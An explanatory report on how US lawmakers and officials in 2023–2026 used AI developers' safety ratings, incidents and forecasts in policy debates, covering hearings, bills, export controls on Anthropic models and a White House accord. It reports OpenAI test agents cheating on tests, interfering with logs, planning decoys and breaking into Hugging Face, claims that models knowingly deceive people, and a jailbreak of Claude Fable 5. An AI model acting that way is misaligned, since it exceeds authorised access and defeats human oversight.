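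Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, then said that his company had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in a textbook. The models of 2023 could supply part of that knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extended the trend and concluded that there was a substantial risk that in two to three years models would supply the rest, which would let many more people carry out large attacks.

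Blumenthal had read the written statements beforehand, and he stated the warning more firmly than Amodei did. He left out the third year and spoke of dangers that people would see, while Amodei spoke of a risk. Amodei's was the only one of the three opening statements to put a date on biological danger. He also told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, which is a reason for caution about any trend drawn from six months of tests.

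Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 twenty-two months after the hearing, but the designation doesn't show that Amodei's forecast came true on time. He had predicted models that could supply every missing step, while Anthropic said in May 2025 only that it could no longer rule out significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The designation is also weak confirmation of the forecast because both came from the same company.

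Two other witnesses discussed human-level AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, said that he and other leading researchers had once thought it was decades or even centuries away and now thought it could come "within a few years or decades". He was worried by the prospect of it arriving in five years, because governments would need longer than that to prepare. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that many researchers saw AGI on the horizon, but that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, were only one part of what it would require. Neither cited the biological findings as a sign of AGI. Blumenthal then quoted the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The example is a good reply to claims that a technology is impossible, but it doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive.

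Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, showed less interest in the timetable. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and called the control of AI by two or three corporations "the true nightmare". The same distrust of the companies shaped how he used the evidence against OpenAI three years later.

### The first designations and the Congress of 2025

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws on 22 May 2025, as part of a budget bill. It voted a few hours before Anthropic announced ASL-3, so nobody could have cited the first designation in that debate. Senators had almost six weeks to consider it before they removed the ban on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the move, objected that the ban would leave children and artists unprotected, and she had raised both subjects at the 2023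 hearing. ASL-3 concerns weapons and doesn't support that argument. The vote is therefore poor evidence that the Senate had accepted the developers' warnings about catastrophe.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the House select committee on competition with China on 25 June 2025, between the two votes. He said Anthropic expected truly transformative systems around the end of 2026. This forecast was about the general power of AI, so it was much closer to the AGI claim than to the danger claim. ASL-3 could not have supported it, because that tier concerned help with weapons. Like the chief executives' predictions that the California committee cited three weeks later, Clark's forecast rested on reasoning that nobody outside the company could check.

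Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act the same year. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026) describes a program in the Department of Energy that would track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. Developers of advanced systems would have to submit information before releasing them, and the program would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control. The government would then depend much less on a company's own rating to learn what a model could do.

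In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate that the world was at the start of its most profound technological revolution, according to the Congressional Record (2026). In March he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the building of new data centers until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. The bill's first finding concerns warnings from experts and industry leaders of catastrophic consequences. A summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), cites Elon Musk's statement that AI and robots would replace all jobs and his comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". It also cites Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

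Musk was using the phrase about the demon in 2014, so it can't be evidence of recent progress. Amodei's prediction concerns broad ability, but a machine that could do half of entry-level office work would still fall well short of AGI. Both statements are less specific than a designation. By March 2026 OpenAI had designated models High in two risk areas. Each designation was for a specific danger and came with a published account of the tests.

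### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Chris Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). He said about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days hiding it, partly by trying to interfere with logs. Painter called the attack an "offshoot" of that larger effort.

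OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach. Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman, its chief executive, on 9 September, after *The New York Times* had published new details. He described agents that worried about being caught and planned to "sacrifice" some agents as decoys, and he pointed out that breaking into other firms could be a federal crime. He also suspected that OpenAI had restricted an independent audit of the breach. He concluded that the country needed mandatory outside audits like those in the bill he and Hawley had introduced a year before. The breach gave him a concrete reason to revive the bill.

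Blumenthal wrote eight days after OpenAI announced the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. He named Astra in his first paragraph, where he worried that changes at OpenAI had made the model "even less auditable and more prone to deception". OpenAI's ratings measure what a model can do, so they don't cover either concern.

Two more senators wrote to Altman the next day, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley opened an investigation and sent a letter in which he asked OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless", as LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, cited the breach and asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information so they could assess the models' risks for themselves.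 OpenAI's spokesman replied that the incident was a warning about the risks that could come with increasingly capable AI. He thus accepted the danger claim and, in general terms, the progress claim.

The Chamber of Progress's complaint in California about hypothetical scenarios could apply to a precautionary designation, but not to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened. The break-in is still limited as evidence, because the agents acted under the particular conditions of one large test and a single event doesn't show how often such things occur. Later in the month, Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, raised the related problem that companies may never report many incidents, so nobody outside knows the full number. The breach also had nothing to do with biological weapons, and the agents showed skill at hacking and coordination, not the broad ability that AGI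 requires.

### Coxon's resignation and the Senate talks

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people, a step beyond AGI, so Coxon's claim was the strongest of those at issue. He made it on his own authority.

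Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, responded to Coxon's announcement by repeating his call for a federal "kill switch" requirement, which would oblige developers to be able to shut a model down. In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were working on a joint safety bill. According to LaCasse, people close to the negotiations told the news site Semafor on 10 September, two days after the announcement, that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. They expected the bill as early as the following week. Two days is very little time to conceive and negotiate a bill, so the resignation probably sped up an effort that older worries had already prompted.

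Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, so he could see how fast the work was going. But his warning was an expert's opinion about where that work would lead, and it included no test results that a senator's staff could examine. OpenAI's evidence on Astra supports a much narrower conclusion, though it at least describes the tests.

Senators were considering a draft with a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws. The provision on state laws revived the 2025 dispute. The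 draft did not depend on any developer's safety tiers.

More than a dozen groups objected to that approach in a letter to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, on 16 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for safety standards set by the government. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts" as evidence that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks. They did not name any safety tier, although OpenAI had announced its Critical rating two weeks earlier.

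One reason may be that a designation fits badly with the rest of their argument. The signatories wrote that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and could not be left to set their own rules. Citing OpenAI's rating as proof of danger would have meant relying on the judgement of a company they had just called untrustworthy. They could reasonably have argued that a company's admission against its own interest deserves more belief than its reassurances, but a high rating can also advertise a model's power, so it isn't simply an admission.

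### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made the most far-reaching proposal. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders' office announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two introduced it on 23 September.

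The sponsors' own documents define superintelligence in two different ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that matches people across such a range is roughly an AGI, so on this wording the bill would ban AGI too. The release announcing the bill, as reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover a system able to disempower humanity, even if it is no better than people at most things. That second test resembles a safety tier because it depends on one dangerous capability.

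In the release, the sponsors listed what "we have learned" in recent months: that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create viruses never seen before, and automate research to build smarter AI. The list matches OpenAI's three risk areas almost exactly, yet it mentions no tier. The developers' own documents support its items unevenly:

- **Hacking.** The Hugging Face breach and the Critical rating for Astra both support the claim.
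- **New viruses.** In June, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors may have had laboratory research in mind, but Anthropic's rating of its own model pointed the other way.
- **Automated research.** OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement only in November, eight weeks after the bill.

Sanders and Casar asserted that "AI is an existential threat to humanity" and that scientists had been clear about it. They did not rely on the designations, which would have supported only a more cautious case. Many scientists do call AI an existential threat, but others disagree about both the danger and its timing. The California working group had noted similar disagreement about AGI.

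The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two AI company employees who backed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, was much more pessimistic and called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their endorsements show that people close to the work take the risk seriously, but they don't establish when superintelligence might arrive.

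Casar's case centered on recursive self-improvement. He told reporters on a call that the bill targets this process, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Self-improvement is the tiered risk area most closely connected to AGI, because automated research could speed up progress in every other ability. A High rating in this area would have been the most relevant designation for his argument, but there was none to cite in September.

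Sanders also invited colleagues to a closed briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". According to LaCasse, the expected speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

### Hawley's hearing and the fear of China

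On 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Altman had declined to appear. Painter described the breach, and Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Hobbhahn told the senators that models already knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, and that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the tools to monitor them.

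Hobbhahn also predicted that leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, which is almost exactly the capability that would put a model at OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Liu's account doesn't connect the forecast with that level, and Hobbhahn's estimate is his own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a future with "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". He co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that the California committee had cited in a footnote. In Congress, as in Sacramento, legislators heard from forecasters, and not through the tiers, that very powerful AI was approaching.

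Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems from hackers, gave the most restrained account of the danger. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial equipment. An AI system had helped an attacker locate the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly try thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The case he described fits OpenAI's High rating better than Critical, because existing attacks become easier but no new ones appear. Gaudette's evidence doesn't contradict Astra's rating, which OpenAI based on browser exploits, but it is a reason not to assume that a Critical model can already shut down a water supply.

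Few of the objections at the hearing concerned the evidence. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because the United States could fall behind if it slowed down and China didn't. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued for better safeguards alongside continued development, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Both could accept every fact about Hugging Face, and every safety rating, and still oppose a pause. A stronger designation might even reinforce their view that America must not let China reach the same capability first.

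Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted their premise. He asked whether a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. This is a good argument against the idea that China would deploy uncontrolled agents at home, but it is less convincing on the race itself, because a government can tightly control AI at home and still build more powerful models for its own use. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, offered a different answer a week later. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that she wanted federal safety standards and a secure line to Beijing for AI emergencies, modeled on the Cold War hotline with Moscow.

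According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He objected that executives who warned of the end of the world also wanted an antitrust exemption and a part in writing the rules. He proposed instead making companies pay for damage their agents cause, and users too if they deploy agents recklessly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, supported new liability rules in his testimony, partly because many criminal laws require proof of human intent, and that requirement is hard to apply to an autonomous system.

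Hawley wanted prosecutors to be able to charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. This liability wouldn't depend on any prediction about AGI, but it could give the safety tiers a new use as evidence of what a company knew. A Critical rating in cybersecurity is a company's own written finding that its model can carry out serious attacks. Such a law would also give companies a reason to rate their models lower.

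### How much the designations counted

The table lists the main evidence in each case and the conclusion that the speakers drew from it.

| Date | Who, and on what occasion | Main evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Blumenthal, opening his hearing | Witnesses' forecasts, chiefly Amodei's | Danger, progress |
| March 2026 | Sanders, data-center bill | Warnings from executives and experts | Danger |
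| 9–10 September 2026 | Blumenthal, Hawley and Van Hollen, letters to OpenAI | Hugging Face breach | Danger |
| 10 September 2026 | Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, talks | Coxon's resignation, according to unnamed sources | Danger from self-improving AI |
| 16 September 2026 | Advocacy groups, letter to Senate leaders | Incidents and whistleblowers | Danger |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar, superintelligence bill | New capabilities, incidents, insiders' warnings | All three |
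| 30 September 2026 | Witnesses at Hawley's hearing | Hugging Face breach, forecasts of automated research | Danger, progress |

Safety designations were the lesser part of the evidence cited in September 2026. This is clearest in the groups' letter and the release accompanying the Sanders-Casar bill, neither of which mentions a tier. It is less certain for the hearing and for Hawley's and Van Hollen's letters, because news coverage can omit a passing reference to a rating, and witnesses submit far more in writing than reporters quote. Still, reporters would probably have mentioned a rating that was central to a senator's argument.

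The developers' policies may still have influenced the debate indirectly. Cantwell's framework lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and loss of human control, and developers rate their models on the first two. But this overlap is weak evidence of influence, because Amodei and Russell warned senators about biological weapons before any company had published a safety tier.

Lawmakers continued to cite executives' statements alongside the incidents. When Sanders announced his superintelligence bill, he argued that the leaders of the major companies "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology" and that it was escaping their control. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Kim, introduced a separate bill on AI risk management. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes that bill in the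 context of executives' alarm about rogue agents and voters' anxiety about AI.

Members left out good evidence that AI has become dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI's finding on Astra was definite, recent and based on described tests, and OpenAI had obvious commercial reasons to avoid restrictions on its product. Leaving out the designations did little to weaken the claim that superintelligence is near, because none of those available in September measured general ability.

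### Where the bills stood after the election

Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the 29th that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill, and any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau and colleagues. In mid-October, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had drafted a bill on catastrophic risk.

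By then Anthropic was circulating its own draft, which would let the government ask a court to block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes critics who thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. A precautionary designation would almost certainly fail Anthropic's test, because a company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability has not identified an imminent attack.

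Democrats won both chambers in November. Cruz told reporters that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*), but President Trump, who has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, can still veto bills. A group of House members from both parties launched a caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate why AI systems malfunction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. The roundup gives no reason for the self-improvement rules, which became public in the same month that OpenAI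 rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in that area.

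## How did the White House and governments abroad respond?

In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide within hours. Officials were reacting to a report that users could get around one model's safeguards, and did not cite a safety tier as a reason. In September, four weeks after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, President Trump settled for a voluntary agreement with the companies. The same day he ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", which makes it harder to tell when an official means machines that surpass people.

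| Date | What the developer had declared | What officials did | What they cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2026 | Anthropic, in April: Claude Mythos Preview is too good at finding software flaws for general release | Ordered a voluntary system for testing models before release | Cyber threats and foreign adversaries |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic: Fable 5 is safe to release with safeguards, Mythos 5 only to selected partners | Imposed export controls on both | Foreign military intelligence, and a reported way around Fable's safeguards |
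| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Signed a voluntary accord with six companies | Public trust and the race with China |
| 4 October 2026 | No new declaration | Created the Super Intelligence Force | American leadership in AI |

### Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the model too good at finding vulnerabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The decision resembled a safety designation because it responded to a dangerous ability, but the stated reason was the ability itself rather than a safety tier.

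Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting leading AI executives, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the approach behind the order. That work therefore began around 21 April, in the same month as the Mythos announcement, which suggests that the model helped to prompt the order. The law firm Crowell & Moring also described Trump as "seemingly" reacting to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

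The executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers may choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release.

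The government was in effect creating its own safety tier. Like OpenAI's High and Critical tiers, it depends on what a model can do, but companies can't change the threshold by rewriting their policies. It covers only cybersecurity, so it would exclude a model that could help design a new biological virus but was poor at hacking. The process is also classified, so outsiders will find it hard to check the government's judgement. California, by contrast, required companies to publish how they define their thresholds.

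### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic's CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 concerned chemical and biological weapons, whereas the dispute that followed was about hacking.

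At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Without the order, Anthropic would have kept Fable on sale.

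Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how the models would help them. The rule he invoked concerns a short list of countries, but he applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere.

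David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave a fuller explanation the next day. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Sacks said the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Officials then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

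Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A source at Anthropic told Axios that Amodei and others talked with officials after learning that the controls were coming, and explained that the jailbreak was simple. If Sacks was right that a refusal came before the order, the control was a last resort. The source's account suggests that Anthropic may have had little chance to change the decision. Both accounts come from interested parties.

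Later events support Sacks's account of the motive. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Sacks had said it would after a fix. But the jailbreak doesn't fully explain the order, because it concerned only Fable and Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5. Fear that foreign spies would obtain the underlying model better explains the wider scope.

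### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon researchers had found the technique. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

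Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison. If the result holds, the jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the export argument is weaker, since Chinese military intelligence could have obtained the same help from a Chinese model.

Sacks's stronger argument, according to New Kerala (2026), was that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation. He asked how a jailbreak that gave access to such a weapon could be anything but serious. This use of Anthropic's own warning against it is the closest an official came in the dispute to citing a developer's declaration, though the warning was about one model and did not declare a safety tier.

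The argument works only if the jailbreak reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous, and Anthropic says it did not. The company had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and the Amazon technique unlocked only routine defensive work within that margin. But only safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A small breach could be an early sign of a larger one. However, Anthropic says that before the launch, the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

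In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he was answering a question about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments are the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic, however, reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because a model with strong safeguards may still be too risky to export, but Kessler gave no findings to show that this one was. House members had requested the factual basis for the order a month earlier, in a letter published by the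 Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

A safety tier couldn't have settled the June dispute, which was about how much of a model's ability remained accessible despite its safeguards. Developers assign tiers largely by testing what a model can do with few restrictions, so Sacks and Amodei could have agreed on Mythos's rating and still disagreed about Fable.

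Anthropic has since proposed a separate scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. Amazon's involvement makes the scale more credible than if Anthropic had written it alone, but companies that sell AI models would still define when a failure counts as severe.

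### Private letters in place of rules

The legal basis of the June order was doubtful. Commerce treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. To apply this rule, the department had to assume that a model "releases" its technology when it answers a prompt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code, and that Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the same rules allow compiled software to be shared with foreigners in the country, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from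 it. One company sued over the order on 23 June.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and contrasts it with the administration's previously hands-off approach. It notes that the Department of War had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some to suspect that the government was singling the company out. Without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had no option except a private order to one company.

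Officials continued to use private channels. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again after his department evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. It also promised officials early access to its strongest models and computing power for their tests.

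At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. This makes the June order less voluntary than its text suggests, because any developer that declines early testing has seen what happened to Fable. Kessler expected more rules on releasing advanced models but said he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

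Anthropic wanted a law and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by Congress and based on technical facts. In June the company lost three weeks of sales because of an order issued without such a process, so its support for legislation was partly self-protection.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump hosted a large group of technology executives at the White House on 29 September and signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six of them: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

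The signatories promised four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them

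Nobody can enforce these promises in court. Trump called them "morally binding".

The accord covers some of the same dangers as the developers' own policies, but its four layers set no level of ability at which a company must do more. A company that rates its model Critical makes the same promises as one that rates its model far below High. The clause on unintended hacking fits the breach of Hugging Face in July better than it fits OpenAI's rating of Astra, because the agents in that breach went beyond their task, whereas a Critical rating describes what a model can do when asked. Neither Crowell & Moring's account of the accord nor IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists AI self-improvement among the areas covered, even though it is the risk most closely tied to superintelligence.

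Trump has rejected broad federal legislation in favor of what he called "tremendous self-policing". His main reason was competition. He said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. The companies had just promised to do the monitoring and audits anyway, which weakens this argument. A law requiring the same work would take an honest company little extra time and would bind the others too. Even the signatories accepted in the accord that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

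When reporters asked why the rules weren't tougher, Trump said that the chief executives "love" America, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Even executives who love their country can misjudge a model. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although no one at the company intended it.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, gave a more substantial reason, warning that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from smaller competitors, a "moat" in his words. Both he and Trump said the government would enforce existing law strictly, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.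 Ferguson's concern is a good reason to be suspicious when a company cites its own high rating in a call for regulation, but the rating may still be correct. Lawmakers could also address his concern by exempting small companies, as California did.

### An official word for AI

On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, public communications and documents other than statutes. The White House wanted a name that captured the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities". Trump himself said "super" was the best and simplest word.

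Researchers use "super intelligence" only for AI that far surpasses people, but Trump's order applies the term to all AI. Its official meaning therefore includes the chatbot that a second order that day set up on America.gov to help people find government services.

The White House made a version of the progress claim by saying that AI was improving rapidly. But the order does not say that machines surpass people or soon will, and Trump cited no safety tier for the change in wording. Anyone who quotes a federal official on "super intelligence" after 29 September therefore needs to check what the official was describing. Trump's executive order of 2 June still used "artificial intelligence", and the new wording four months later is not evidence that the technology changed.

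### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members, and Ferguson is a vice chair. The group is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around 1 February 2027.

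The Force held its first meeting in late October. One of its tasks is to consider whether existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. Josh Hawley had raised a similar question at his Senate hearing in September, though he also wanted new laws.

Officials met the AI companies again in early December, as iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and the independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping the accord. Less than three weeks before the December meeting, OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement. The new deadlines are for promises the companies made in September, before that rating. Trump still maintained that nobody could slow AI down and did not share the fear that people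 might lose control of it.

### Britain and other governments

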